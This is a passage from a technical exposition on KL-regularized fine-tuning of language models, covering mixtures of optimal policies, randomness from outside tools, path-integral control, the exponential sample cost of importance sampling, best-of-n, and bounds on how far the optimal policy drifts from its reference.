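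In the steady pattern this policy drifts by 0.11 nats per letter, or about 111 nats over 1,000 letters. But its total reward can also grow with the length of the text, so the usual assumption that r stays within [0, R] for a fixed R does not hold. Modern language models can condition on thousands of earlier tokens, and their rewards usually depend on the whole response. The matrix form would require a separate state for each possible context, so it is more useful for understanding the optimum than for computing it.

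### Mixing solved problems

Linear equations have a convenient property: a weighted sum of solutions is again a solution. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, used this to build new controllers from old ones. Suppose that we have solved the problem for several rewards r_k, all with the same reference policy and the same β, and want to solve it for a reward r that satisfies

exp(r/β) = Σ_k w_k exp(r_k/β)

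with positive weights w_k. The desirability of every prefix is then z = Σ_k w_k z_k, and the optimal policy mixes the component policies token by token:

π*(token | prefix) = Σ_k m_k(prefix) · π*_k(token | prefix), with m_k(prefix) = w_k z_k(prefix) / z(prefix)

For whole responses, this is the same as choosing one component k with probability m_k(start) and sampling the entire text from it. At a later prefix, m_k is the probability that component k was the one chosen, given the text so far. Todorov tested the idea on a simulated arm with two targets. The mixed controller moved the hand toward one of the targets depending on where the hand started, and it could switch targets if something pushed the hand off course.

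Mixing also limits drift. KL divergence is convex, which here means that the drift of a mixture is at most the average drift of its components:

KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ Σ_k m_k(start) · KL(π*_k‖π_ref)

The mixture's KL divergence from the reference model equals the weighted average of its components' divergences minus Σ_k m_k(start) KL(π*_k‖π*), a term between 0 and ln K for K components. The mixture therefore drifts no further than the component that drifts furthest.

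For example, suppose one component rewards "ab" in the two-letter tree, the other rewards "ba", and each has weight one half. Each component drifts by 0.47 nats. Their mixture produces "ab" and "ba" with probability 0.40 each and drifts by only 0.20 nats, because the components' opposite biases in the first letter cancel out.

These results do not apply when developers combine several goals by adding the rewards, as they usually do. Compositionality requires adding the exponentials of the rewards, but adding the rewards multiplies those exponentials. Roughly speaking, the mixture rule covers a reward for satisfying any one of the goals, whereas a sum of rewards favors satisfying all of them. The limit on drift can fail for sums. For example, adding the "ab" reward to itself has the same effect as halving β, and raises the drift from 0.47 to 1.12 nats.

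### Randomness the policy does not control

Many language models now search the web, run programs or hold long conversations, so part of the text comes from search engines, programs and users. Training can change how often a model sends a certain search query, but not what the search engine returns for it.

The linear equation still holds when a tool adds text, provided the tool's output depends only on the text so far. Each token then determines the next state, which includes the appended output. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), most practical training with checkable rewards happens in deterministic environments of this kind, such as mathematics problems with symbolic checkers and programs run on fixed tests. Human users and live tools whose answers change over time are not deterministic in this sense.

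Bušić and Meyn (2018), in *Action-Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Kullback–Leibler Cost*, explain what goes wrong when the outside world is random. They take Todorov's car on a hill and add wind and rain. The linear solution reweights every transition, including those caused by the weather, so the controller would have to change the weather to carry it out. Their remedy is to split the state into a part that the controller moves and a part that nature moves with fixed probabilities. Applied to a language model, with s for the text so far, a for the model's next token or message and o for the outside reply, their result reads

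π*(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp( E_o[V(s, a, o)] / β )

where V = β ln z is the highest J attainable from then on. The policy averages the value over possible replies first and exponentiates afterwards. The equation for z becomes

z(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · exp( Σ_o P(o | s, a) ln z(s, a, o) )

The logarithm makes the equation nonlinear, so the eigenvector method no longer works. Bušić and Meyn use a differential equation to track the solution as the weight on the reward grows from zero. They solved an example with more than 1,000 states in under an hour on a laptop.

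*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) sets up the corresponding objective for models that write code, read the interpreter's output and continue. Its KL penalty covers only the model's own actions, so the main change to the training method was to mask the tokens that came from outside the model.

If we keep the linear equation anyway and average exp(r/β) over both tokens and outside replies, we get the exact posterior from the Bayesian interpretation, which reweights the environment's random outcomes as well as the model's choices. Liu contrasts this with the soft-optimal policy, which maximises J while leaving the environment's probabilities unchanged, and illustrates the difference with a "jackpot" problem. In a one-step version, a model can either take a safe option that gives a reward of 0.25 or make a tool call that gives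 a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The reference policy picks each option half the time, and β = 0.1.

Under the exact posterior, the gamble has desirability 0.99 + 0.01e¹⁰ = 221, while the safe option has e^{2.5} = 12.2. The gamble's desirability is so high because the posterior also raises its chance of paying off from 1% to 99.6%, although the real chance stays at 1%. The soft-optimal policy instead weights the gamble by exp(0.01/0.1) = 1.11 and the safe option by 12.2, so it mostly chooses the safe option.

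| Policy | Probability of gambling | Average reward | Drift, nats | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.130 | 0 | 0.130 |
| Choices of the exact posterior | 0.95 | 0.023 | 0.49 | −0.026 |
| Soft-optimal policy | 0.08 | 0.230 | 0.41 | 0.189 |

A policy that copies the posterior's choices drifts by half a nat and ends up worse than the reference. Developers could make this mistake without writing down a posterior, by sampling episodes from the reference, weighting each by exp(r/β) and training the model to imitate its own tokens in the weighted data. Even if training worked perfectly, the result would be the gambler in the middle row, because episodes that earned a high reward by luck get as much weight as those that earned it through good decisions.

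The exact posterior is also much harder to learn. Liu proves that estimating it can take exponentially many samples in H/β, where H is the effective number of steps, because the estimate depends on jackpots too rare to appear in the data. In simulations of the jackpot problem, eight samples per choice were enough to bring the average error in the soft-optimal probability below 0.1, but the posterior's error stayed large until the number of samples reached roughly e^{H/(2β)}.

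When the environment is random, Liu's version of the optimality-gap identity still holds, because the environment's probabilities are the same under any two policies and cancel in the ratio between them. The formula exp(r/β)/Z for the probability ratio of a whole response no longer holds, and neither does the limit of R/β on the span of log-ratios.

To see why, suppose a model has up to three attempts at a tool call that succeeds half the time. A success earns 1 and ends the episode, and declining to make the call ends it with nothing. The reference makes the call with probability e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, at each opportunity, and β = 0.1. The soft-optimal policy makes it with probability 0.61, then 0.59, then 0.50. An episode with three failed calls earns no reward, yet it is about 590,000 times as likely under the optimum as under the reference, a log-ratio of 13.3 nats. In a deterministic setting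 with R = 1, no response could have a log-ratio above R/β = 10 nats, and a response with zero reward could never become more likely. The expected drift over an episode is still at most R/β, because J is at least as high for the optimum as for the reference, whose J cannot be negative.

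## Path integrals and the cost of sampling the optimum

The desirability z of an unfinished response is an average over the ways the reference policy would finish it, so we can estimate it by sampling completions from that policy. Control theorists call this method path-integral control and use it to steer noisy physical systems. Sampling avoids the enormous table of prefixes that an exact solution needs, but the number of samples required grows exponentially with how far the optimal policy drifts from the reference.

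### Steering a noisy system

Path-integral control applies to systems that move continuously according to

dx = a(x) dt + B(x) (u dt + σ dω)

Here x is the state, a(x) is its motion when left alone, u is the control, dω is random noise and σ is the noise strength. The matrix B determines which parts of the state the control and the noise can push. In Todorov's example of a point mass, the state consists of a position and a velocity. The control and the noise are both forces, so they change the velocity directly and the position only through it. The controller pays a cost per unit of time of

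q(x) + ‖u‖²/(2σ²)

The quadratic term looks like a fuel bill, but it is also a KL divergence. To see why, cut time into short steps of length h. Without control, the next state has a Gaussian distribution with mean x + h a(x) and covariance hσ²BBᵀ. The control moves the mean by hBu and leaves the covariance alone. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance is half the squared distance between their means, measured in units of the noise, which here is h‖u‖²/(2σ²). By the chain rule these terms add up along a path, and as h shrinks to zero the sum becomes

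KL(controlled paths ‖ uncontrolled paths) = E[ ∫ ‖u‖²/(2σ²) dt ]

In *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026) derive the same identity without dividing time into steps. They use Girsanov's theorem, which compares the noise a given path would require with and without the control.

Control and noise have to enter through the same matrix B for this to work. If the controller could move the point mass's position directly while the noise acted only on its velocity, the controlled paths would contain jumps that never happen without control, and the KL divergence would be infinite. If the noise instead acted on something the controller cannot influence, the KL solution would require shifting that noise toward favorable outcomes, which the controller cannot do. The same problem arises with tool calls, because the model cannot choose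 their outcomes.

When the condition holds, the desirability is

z(x) = E_uncontrolled[ exp( −∫ q dt ) | start at x ]

with any final cost included in the exponent. Kappen showed that this average replaces the usual backward calculation from the goal. One can let the system run forwards without control many times and average the results. The best control is then u* = σ²Bᵀ∇ ln z, a push in the direction in which ln z rises fastest.

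Suppose a particle starts at 0, moves at random with σ = 1 for one unit of time, and must finish above 3. Its desirability at the start is the probability that it finishes above 3 without control, 0.00135. The optimal controller always succeeds and uses an average energy of −ln 0.00135 = 6.6 nats. A constant push of u = 3 uses only 4.5 nats but fails half the time. Without control, about one path in 740 succeeds. Since 740 ≈ e^6.6, the number of uncontrolled paths one has to simulate to learn the optimal control grows exponentially with the energy that control uses.

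### From paths to responses

*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) formulates the problem in discrete time over whole trajectories and recovers the continuous version as a limit with Gaussian noise. Text generation fits the discrete form directly. The prompt fixes the starting state, the reference policy supplies the randomness, and the control energy is the sum of the per-token KLs. The condition on control and noise holds automatically because both act only through the choice of token.

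The gradient formula does not carry over to language models, because there are no small steps between tokens. A continuous controller can only shift the distribution of the next state, which is enough because ln z is nearly linear across the range of the noise over a very short time. Reweighting a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only moves its mean. A single token can change ln z by several nats, so a language model has to reshape its whole next-token distribution.

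Exact calculation becomes impractical even for small discrete problems. For Kappen and colleagues, planning how to stack four blocks on six positions within eleven steps required about 15 gigabytes of memory. Sampling needs no such table. For one prompt, draw n responses from the reference policy and compute

Ẑ = (1/n) Σ_i exp( r(y_i)/β )

The expected value of Ẑ is Z. Choosing one of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(r/β) gives an approximate draw from π*. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The same method estimates z for any prefix, using continuations of that prefix.

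### The exponential price of drift

Dividing the estimate by the true value gives

Ẑ/Z = (1/n) Σ_i π*(y_i)/π_ref(y_i)

so its accuracy depends only on how the probability ratio varies among the reference's responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions about exp(L) samples are both necessary and sufficient, where L = KL(π*‖π_ref).

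The necessity is easy to see. L is the average log-ratio of responses drawn from π*. Suppose that nearly all of these responses have a log-ratio close to L. They then account for nearly all of Z, but the reference writes each of them about e^L times less often than π* does, so their total probability under the reference is only about e^−L. A sample much smaller than e^L will probably contain none of them, and Ẑ will be too low. With n = exp(L − t), the precise statement is

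P( Ẑ ≥ (1 − ε)Z ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P_π*( log-ratio ≤ L − t/2 ) / (1 − ε)

With n = exp(L + t), on the other hand, the average error is small as long as few responses from π* have a log-ratio far above L:

E|Ẑ/Z − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2 √P_π*( log-ratio > L + t/2 )

An optimum that drifts by 10 nats therefore requires about e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 samples per prompt, and one that drifts by 20 nats requires about 485 million. The letter-switching policy from the Markov-chain example drifts by 111 nats over 1,000 letters, which would require about 10⁴⁸ samples.

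These figures are reliable only on a logarithmic scale. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples amounts to estimating the behaviour of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from sequences of 100 fair tosses. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which gives an estimated sample size of about 3,700 sequences. But the log-ratio typically varies by about 3.9 nats either way. Only about one in 3,700 fair sequences has 68 or more heads, although such sequences make up about 70% of the target distribution. A sample size based on the variance of the ratio would be about 2.8 million, which is more than necessary.

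The rule fails when the log-ratio does not cluster around its average. Suppose a program marks answers 0 or 1, β = 0.1, and the reference is right with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about once in 22,000 attempts. Then Z = 2 and π* is right half the time. Its correct answers have a log-ratio of 9.3 and its wrong ones −0.7, so L is only 4.3 nats. The rule therefore gives e^4.3, or about 74 samples, but 74 samples from the reference have a 99.7% chance of containing no correct answer.

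*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that covers such cases. In a sequence of increasingly hard problems, Ẑ/Z tends to 1 if and only if the probability ratio of a response drawn from π* becomes negligible compared with n. Here half of π*'s probability is on responses with a ratio of 11,000, so n must be much larger than 11,000. Beh and colleagues also prove that sampling succeeds when ln n is many times larger than the KL divergence, however the log-ratio is distributed.

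An estimate may look precise even when the sample is too small. If all 74 answers are wrong, they all have the same weight, so the estimated variance is zero and Ẑ = 1, although the true value is 2. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance is likely to fall below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. They propose checking the heaviest response's share of the total weight instead, since a large share means that the sample is too small. They acknowledge that this check can also fail. It would fail here because each wrong answer has only 1/74 of the weight.

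*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives another lower limit on the sample size that is exponential in the KL divergence. It suggests meeting the limit either by drawing more samples or by bringing the target closer to the sampling distribution. For a language model, the second option means raising β and accepting less drift.

### Sampling from a better policy

The samples can come from a policy π other than the reference, but each response then needs the weight exp(r/β) · π_ref(y)/π(y) to keep the average correct. This weight equals Z · π*(y)/π(y), so the number of samples needed is now roughly exp(KL(π*‖π)). If π is π*, every weight equals Z and a single sample is enough. Thijssen (2014), in *Path integral control and state-dependent feedback*, proved the corresponding result for continuous systems, where the variance falls to zero as the sampling control approaches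 the optimum. Kappen (2015), in *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference*, concludes that better samplers are also better controllers. One can therefore alternate between using samples to improve the control and using the improved control to draw more useful samples.

However, a policy can score well on the regularized objective and still need many samples to approximate π*. The optimality gap limits KL(π‖π*), but the number of samples needed depends on KL(π*‖π). For example, a policy might give zero probability to responses that make up half of π*'s probability and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. Its optimality gap is only 0.69β, but no number of samples from it will recover the missing responses.

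### Best-of-n

The simplest way to use samples from the reference is to draw n responses and return the one with the highest reward. This method, best-of-n, has no β, and n alone controls the drift. To calculate it, rank all responses by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the rank u of a reference response is uniformly distributed. The highest of n such ranks has density n u^(n−1), which is also the probability ratio. Averaging its logarithm gives

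ln n + (n − 1) E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats. Researchers long used it as the exact drift of best-of-n, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. For example, suppose a model has two equally likely responses and one is better. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time, and its drift never exceeds ln 2 = 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

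The error comes from treating ranks as continuous, which fails when the same response is sampled more than once. If the reference gives no response a probability above δ, the formula overstates the drift by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This is usually negligible for long free-form text, because a response of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶ even if every token has probability 0.9. The error may not be negligible when answers are short or scores are tied. The last column of the table gives the exact drift when a program marks responses right or wrong, the reference is right 10% of the time, and ties are broken at random.

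| n | Upper bound on KL, nats | Upper bound on win rate against the reference | KL with right-or-wrong scores, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 91% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99.0% | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 2.30 |

The win rate is the chance that the chosen response scores higher than a new one drawn from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues show that it cannot exceed n/(n + 1), so most of the possible gain in win rate comes at a small drift. Large drifts again require many samples, with at least 60,000 responses needed to reach 10 nats.

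Best-of-n also limits the maximum probability ratio to n, because it returns one of n samples from the reference. With n = 1,000, a behaviour that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a reference response has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in the selected one, even if the reward model scores it highly. The bound doesn't depend on assumptions about the reward or on a trained approximation of π*, so it holds exactly for real systems that sample from their reference this way.

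### When best-of-n approaches the optimum

Several experiments have found that best-of-n matches or beats models trained by reinforcement learning when compared at equal drift. No policy can earn a higher average reward than π* at the same drift, so a trained model that loses such a comparison must have fallen short of the optimum. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* explains why best-of-n does so well by proving that it approaches π* in a simplified setting. Each response has T tokens, the reference draws them independently from one fixed distribution, and the reward is a sum of separate scores for the tokens. Set n = exp(Tδ), and let π* be the best policy with a drift of at most δ nats per token. Then

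(1/T) KL(best-of-n ‖ π*) → 0 as T → ∞

The proof compares rewards. In long responses the average reward per token is almost always close to its mean, and the probability of a higher average s falls off like exp(−T·I(s)), where I(s) measures how rare that average is. With exp(Tδ) attempts, the best response reaches roughly the level at which I(s) = δ. The optimal policy with a drift of δ per token has the same average. For any policy π within the cap on drift, the optimality-gap identity gives

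KL(π‖π*) ≤ ( E_π*[r] − E_π[r] ) / β

so when the shortfall in reward per token vanishes, the KL divergence per token vanishes too. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the theorem from independent tokens to Markov chains, with rewards that are sums over adjacent pairs of states.

Both theorems concern the divergence per token, so the total divergence over a long response may still be large. The required n is also impractically large unless δ is tiny. At 0.1 nats per token and 1,000 tokens, it is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. A sum of local scores cannot in general represent whether a proof is valid or an essay answers the question, because these depend on the whole response.

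There is some evidence for short responses as well. In numerical tests with random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* found a divergence of at most 0.01 nats between best-of-n and π* for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, the divergence stayed below 0.5 nats. Exact agreement is rare because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards, while π* also depends on their sizes. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that for a single choice without ties, the two coincide only if the reference's rewards follow an exponential distribution in which, in the notation used here, the probability of a reward below l is exp( (l − b)/(β(n − 1)) ) for some highest reward b.

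Right-or-wrong scores, which are almost all ties, are a simpler case. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking and π* both keep the reference's relative probabilities among correct answers and among wrong ones. For each prompt, best-of-n is therefore exactly π* at some value of β that varies by prompt. With n = 10, β is 0.35 if the reference is right 10% of the time and 0.14 if it is right half the time. Best-of-n applies a weaker penalty to the easier of these prompts, whereas training on J uses the same β for both.

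## How far the exact optimum can drift

Sampling from π* gets exponentially harder as its drift grows, so it helps to know how large that drift can be. Taking the logarithm of π*(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z and averaging over responses from π* gives it exactly:

KL(π*‖π_ref) = E_π*[r]/β − ln Z

To evaluate this, a developer would need to know how often the reference policy earns each reward, including the rare high rewards that can dominate Z and may never appear in a sample. The four bounds below assume only that rewards lie between 0 and R, though one also uses how often the reference policy produces a best response.

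### Four bounds

The reference policy has no drift, so its regularized objective is simply its average reward. Since π* has the highest J of any policy,

E_π*[r] − β KL(π*‖π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r]

Rearranging gives the reward-gain bound:

KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ ( E_π*[r] − E_ref[r] ) / β ≤ R/β

An identity that Song and Zhu (2026) use in *Potential emergence in LLM agents* shows how loose the middle expression is:

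KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*) = ( E_π*[r] − E_ref[r] ) / β

The bound therefore exceeds the drift by exactly the forward KL. It is nearly tight when π* adds a small amount of text that the reference almost never writes. In the earlier example, where dangerous instructions rose from one in a million to one in a hundred, the drift was 0.082 nats and the forward KL was only 0.010. When the penalty is strong, the two KLs are nearly equal, so the bound is about twice the drift. When the penalty is weak, π* may give almost no probability to most of what the reference writes, which makes the forward KL large.

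A given gain in reward also requires a minimum amount of drift. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses Pinsker's inequality to show that a policy's gain in average reward is at most R√(KL/2). A policy that raises the average reward by g must therefore drift by at least 2(g/R)² nats.

The next bound comes from asking how the drift changes as the penalty weakens. Let t = 1/β, and let E_t and Var_t be the mean and variance under the reference reweighted by exp(tr). The derivative of ln Z with respect to t is E_t[r], and the derivative of E_t[r] is Var_t(r). The drift is t E_t[r] − ln Z, so its derivative is t Var_t(r), because the two E_t[r] terms cancel. Starting from zero drift at t = 0,

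KL(π*‖π_ref) = ∫₀^{1/β} t Var_t(r) dt ≤ R²/(8β²)

The inequality holds because a quantity between 0 and R has variance at most R²/4, with equality when the quantity is 0 half the time and R the other half. The integral also shows that raising β always lowers the drift, unless every response has the same reward, in which case the drift is zero at any β.

Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, explain the same variance bound in the setting of data privacy. The exponential mechanism picks an option with a probability that grows exponentially with its score, and the aim is to limit how much the choice reveals about any one person in the data. Their proof needs only that the log-ratio X between two distributions stays within an interval of length η. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, then gives

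ln E[e^(−X)] ≤ −E[X] + η²/8

If we average over the distribution in the numerator, E[X] is the KL divergence and E[e^(−X)] is 1, so the KL is at most η²/8. For π* and the reference, η is R/β, so the bound is R²/(8β²).

The variance bound is smaller than R/β when β is above R/8, and larger when β is below it. Neither is exact. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, derive the largest KL possible for a given ε = R/β:

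ε/(e^ε − 1) + ln( (e^ε − 1)/ε ) − 1

At ε = 1, the worst-case KL divergence of π* from the reference is 0.123 nats, close to the variance bound of 0.125. At ε = 8, the variance bound and R/β both give 8 nats, but the worst case is only 4.92. At ε = 10, it is 6.70. A right-or-wrong reward can attain this maximum. For ε = 10, this happens when the reference succeeds about once in 2,450 attempts, and π* then succeeds 90% of the time.

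Both bounds require the reward to have a fixed range, and rescaling a reward does not give it one. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, rescaled theirs to a standard deviation of 1. If rewards under the reference model were normally distributed with that standard deviation, Var_t would be 1 at every t and the drift would be 1/(2β²), which is 50 nats at β = 0.1. The average reward would rise by ten standard deviations. A real reward model's scores are unlikely to follow a normal curve that far, but fixing their standard deviation does not by itself prevent it.

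The best-response bound does not involve β at all. Let r_max be the highest reward among responses that the reference can write, and let p be the total probability that it gives to responses with that reward. These responses alone contribute p·exp(r_max/β) to Z, and the average reward under π* is at most r_max. Substituting both facts into the formula for the drift gives

KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ r_max/β − ( ln p + r_max/β ) = ln(1/p)

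As β shrinks towards zero, π* tends to the reference restricted to its best responses, whose drift is exactly ln(1/p), so the bound is tight for weak penalties. It is most useful when many responses share the top score, as when a program marks answers right or wrong. A learned reward model may give its highest score to a single text. If that text has 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, ln(1/p) is 105 nats. The same argument gives a more useful bound for such cases. If a fraction p_s of the reference's responses score within s of the maximum, then KL ≤ ln(1/p_s) + s/β. With 1% of responses within 0.05 of the top and β = 0.1, this bound is 5.1 nats.

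The last bound concerns individual responses. Since exp(r/β) and Z both lie between 1 and exp(R/β), their quotient satisfies

exp(−R/β) ≤ π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(R/β)

This ratio bound holds for every event, however rare. The upper limit is nearly reached when high-scoring responses are so rare that they barely affect Z, and the lower limit when nearly all responses have the top score. These two cases cannot occur together. Rogers and Steinke point out that the log-ratios must lie in a single interval of length R/β that contains zero, because when two distributions each sum to 1, neither can be larger than the other everywhere. If p is known and 1/p is below the upper limit, 1/p can replace it, because Z is at least p·exp(r_max/β).

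### A right-or-wrong reward

Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to others, and the reference model is correct 1% of the time. Then R = 1 and p = 0.01, and the best-response bound is ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats for every β.

| β | Success rate of π* | Drift, nats | Reward gain divided by β | R/β | R²/(8β²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 2 | 0.5 |
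| 0.2 | 0.600 | 2.09 | 2.95 | 5 | 3.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 4.56 | 9.86 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | 4.61 | 19.8 | 20 | 50 |

At β = 0.1, R/β and the variance bound are both more than twice the actual drift, while the best-response bound exceeds it by only 0.05 nats. At β = 1, the variance bound is the tightest we can calculate before training, but it is still more than ten times the actual drift. Dividing the actual reward gain by β gives a tighter bound but requires knowing how often π* succeeds.

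The drift rises unevenly as β falls. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.07 nats, halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 2.46, and halving it again to 0.05 adds only 0.05. This pattern follows from the integral, because the variance of the reward is q(1 − q), where q is the success rate, and is small when π* nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. The variance reaches its maximum of 1/4 when q is one half, at β = 1/ln 99 ≈ 0.22. The variance bound overestimates the drift because it uses this maximum at every β.

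The tightness of the ratio bound also depends on β. At β = 1, correct answers become 2.67 times as likely, close to the limit of e = 2.72. At β = 0.1, the limit is 22,026, but correct answers already make up 1% of the reference's responses, so they cannot become more than 100 times as likely. They become 99.6 times as likely, and wrong answers become 221 times less likely.

### Responses the reference cannot write

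The formula for π* multiplies each reference probability by a finite number, so a response with probability zero under the reference also has probability zero under π*, whatever the reward or β. The "best responses" in the best-response bound are therefore the best that the reference can generate, and they may still be poor.

With a right-or-wrong reward, π* is identical to the reference on any question that the reference always or never answers correctly, because all its answers to that question get the same reward. All the drift comes from questions that the reference answers correctly only some of the time.

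Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, because the last step of the network gives every token a positive probability. Zeros arise mainly when a developer cuts off unlikely tokens during sampling. But a tiny probability has almost the same effect as a zero unless β is very small. If the only correct proof has probability 10⁻⁴⁶ under the reference, then at β = 0.1 its probability under π* is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴². For that probability to reach one half, β would have to be about 0.009.

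Aminian and colleagues measure how well the reference covers the optimum by averaging the probability ratio over responses from π*. The logarithm of this average lies between the drift and the logarithm of the maximum ratio. In the example above with β = 0.1, the average is 99.1, so a typical response from π* is about 99 times as likely under π* as under the reference.

### Response length

None of the four bounds contains the response length T. A response of any length receives a single reward of at most R, so the KL penalty at the optimum cannot exceed R. With R/β = 10, a response of 1,000 tokens can drift by at most 0.01 nats per token on average, and one of 10,000 tokens by at most 0.001. The best-response bound can still grow with length indirectly, because p is often smaller for tasks that need longer answers.

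Without a bounded reward, small changes to token probabilities can compound into enormous changes to response probabilities. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, note that a policy that at most doubles the probability of each token can still make some response of T tokens 2^T times as likely. When R/β = 10, the exact optimum can make a response at most e¹⁰, or about 2^14.4, times as likely. It can therefore double the probabilities of more than 14 tokens in a response only if it lowers the probabilities of others. The token rule for π* guarantees this limit because the intermediate desirabilities cancel when the token probability ratios are multiplied.

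If each token instead receives its own reward of up to ρ, and the total reward is the sum of these, the range of the total is R = Tρ. The reward-gain bound then grows in proportion to T, the variance bound grows with T², and the limit on the probability ratio becomes exp(Tρ/β).

Rohatgi and colleagues use an example in which each token is 0 or 1 with equal probability under the reference, and π* multiplies a response's weight by e for every 1 it contains. This corresponds to a reward of 1 for each 1, with β = 1. The optimum writes a 1 with probability 0.73 and drifts by 0.11 nats per token, or 111 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bounds for the whole response are R/β = 1,000 nats, R²/(8β²) = 125,000 nats and ln(1/p) = 693 nats. The second, the variance bound, is so loose because it allows for all the tokens changing together, whereas here they are independent. Applying it to each token separately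 and adding the results gives 125 nats, close to the actual 111.

The choice of reward can matter more than β. With the same reference, 1,000 tokens and β = 0.1, the optimum drifts by 0.69 nats if only the last token counts and a 1 there earns a reward of 1. It drifts by 0.0125 nats if the reward is the fraction of 1s in the response, and by 693 nats if the reward is the number of 1s. Dividing a summed reward by the number of tokens, T, has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying β by T.

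Liu considers decision processes with a reward of up to 1 per step and an effective horizon of about H steps due to discounting. The KL divergence at any single step is at most H/β. Comparing J for whole trajectories shows that the discounted total is also at most H/β, which is tighter than the H²/β obtained by summing the per-step bound.

### Resetting the reference

Developers sometimes train in rounds and use the result of each round as the reference for the next. Suppose the reward and β stay the same and every round reaches its exact optimum. Each round multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β) and normalises, so after m rounds

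π_m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( m r(y)/β )

where π_ref is the original reference. The result is the same as a single round with penalty strength β/m. The limits on the total drift loosen to mR/β and m²R²/(8β²), and the probability ratios can now range from exp(−mR/β) to exp(mR/β). Only the best-response bound stays at ln(1/p), because it does not depend on β. If the rounds use different rewards r_k and penalties β_k, the exponent is the sum of the r_k/β_k, and p then refers to the responses that maximise this sum.

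The drift within each round can stay small even when the final policy is far from the original reference. In the right-or-wrong example with β = 1 and ten rounds, no round's policy drifts more than 0.125 nats from that round's reference, and the ten drifts add up to only 0.49 nats. But the final policy is the optimum for β = 0.1, which succeeds 99.6% of the time and has drifted 4.56 nats from the original reference.

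Adding the ten figures does not give the total drift, because each is an average over a different policy's outputs. In the first round, the log-probability of a correct answer rises by 0.98 nats, but only 2.7% of the outputs from that round's policy are correct, so the rise adds little to that round's drift. Nearly all of the final policy's outputs are correct, so the same rise adds almost its full amount to the total drift.

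Song and Zhu tested repeated resets on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The model had to choose which of several safety tests to run next, or which step of a physics solution to check. Training lasted eight rounds with β = 0.375 and a new reference after each round, so exact optimisation would have ended at an effective β of 0.047. They estimated the actual effective β from changes in average reward and in the model's choices, fitting one correction factor per task across all rounds. It was about 3.0 times the theoretical value on the safety task and 3.5 times on the physics task, or 0.14 and 0.16 after the last round. The model had moved about a third as far along the theoretical path as predicted. Song and Zhu attribute the shortfall to limited training, since the factor was close to 1 in runs on the safety task with β of 1.5 or more.

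Some training methods reset the reference continually. Zhang proposes measuring the KL penalty from whichever recent checkpoint generated the training data, with no separate reference model. This simplifies training when many machines generate text at once, but the penalty then limits the size of each step, not the total distance from the original model. With R = 1 and β = 10, each exact step drifts by at most 0.00125 nats. After 1,000 steps, each starting from the last, the exponent is 100r, and the reward-gain bound allows up to 100 nats of total drift. Zhang notes that a real update need not reach its target, so actual drift may be much smaller, but the penalty does not guarantee this.

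### Randomness from outside

When users, search engines or live tools contribute text, π* means the soft-optimal policy. The outside replies cancel in the probability ratio, so J still penalises the drift over a whole episode. The reward-gain bound therefore holds unchanged, but the ratio bound can fail.

To see why, let V be the highest J attainable from a given point onwards, and add up the log-ratios of the model's choices over an episode:

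ln( π*(episode)/π_ref(episode) ) = ( r − V(start) − L ) / β

L measures luck by adding up, for each outside reply, the value of V after that reply minus the average of V over the possible replies. Without outside randomness, L is zero, V(start) is β ln Z, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With outside randomness, L still averages zero under any policy, so the expected drift has the same form as before. But in an unlucky episode L is negative, which raises the ratio. If bad luck leads the model to take a second action that was rare under the reference, the ratios of the two actions multiply, and the product can exceed exp(R/β). This happened in the earlier example with three attempts at a tool call, where the log-ratio reached 13.3 although R/β was 10.

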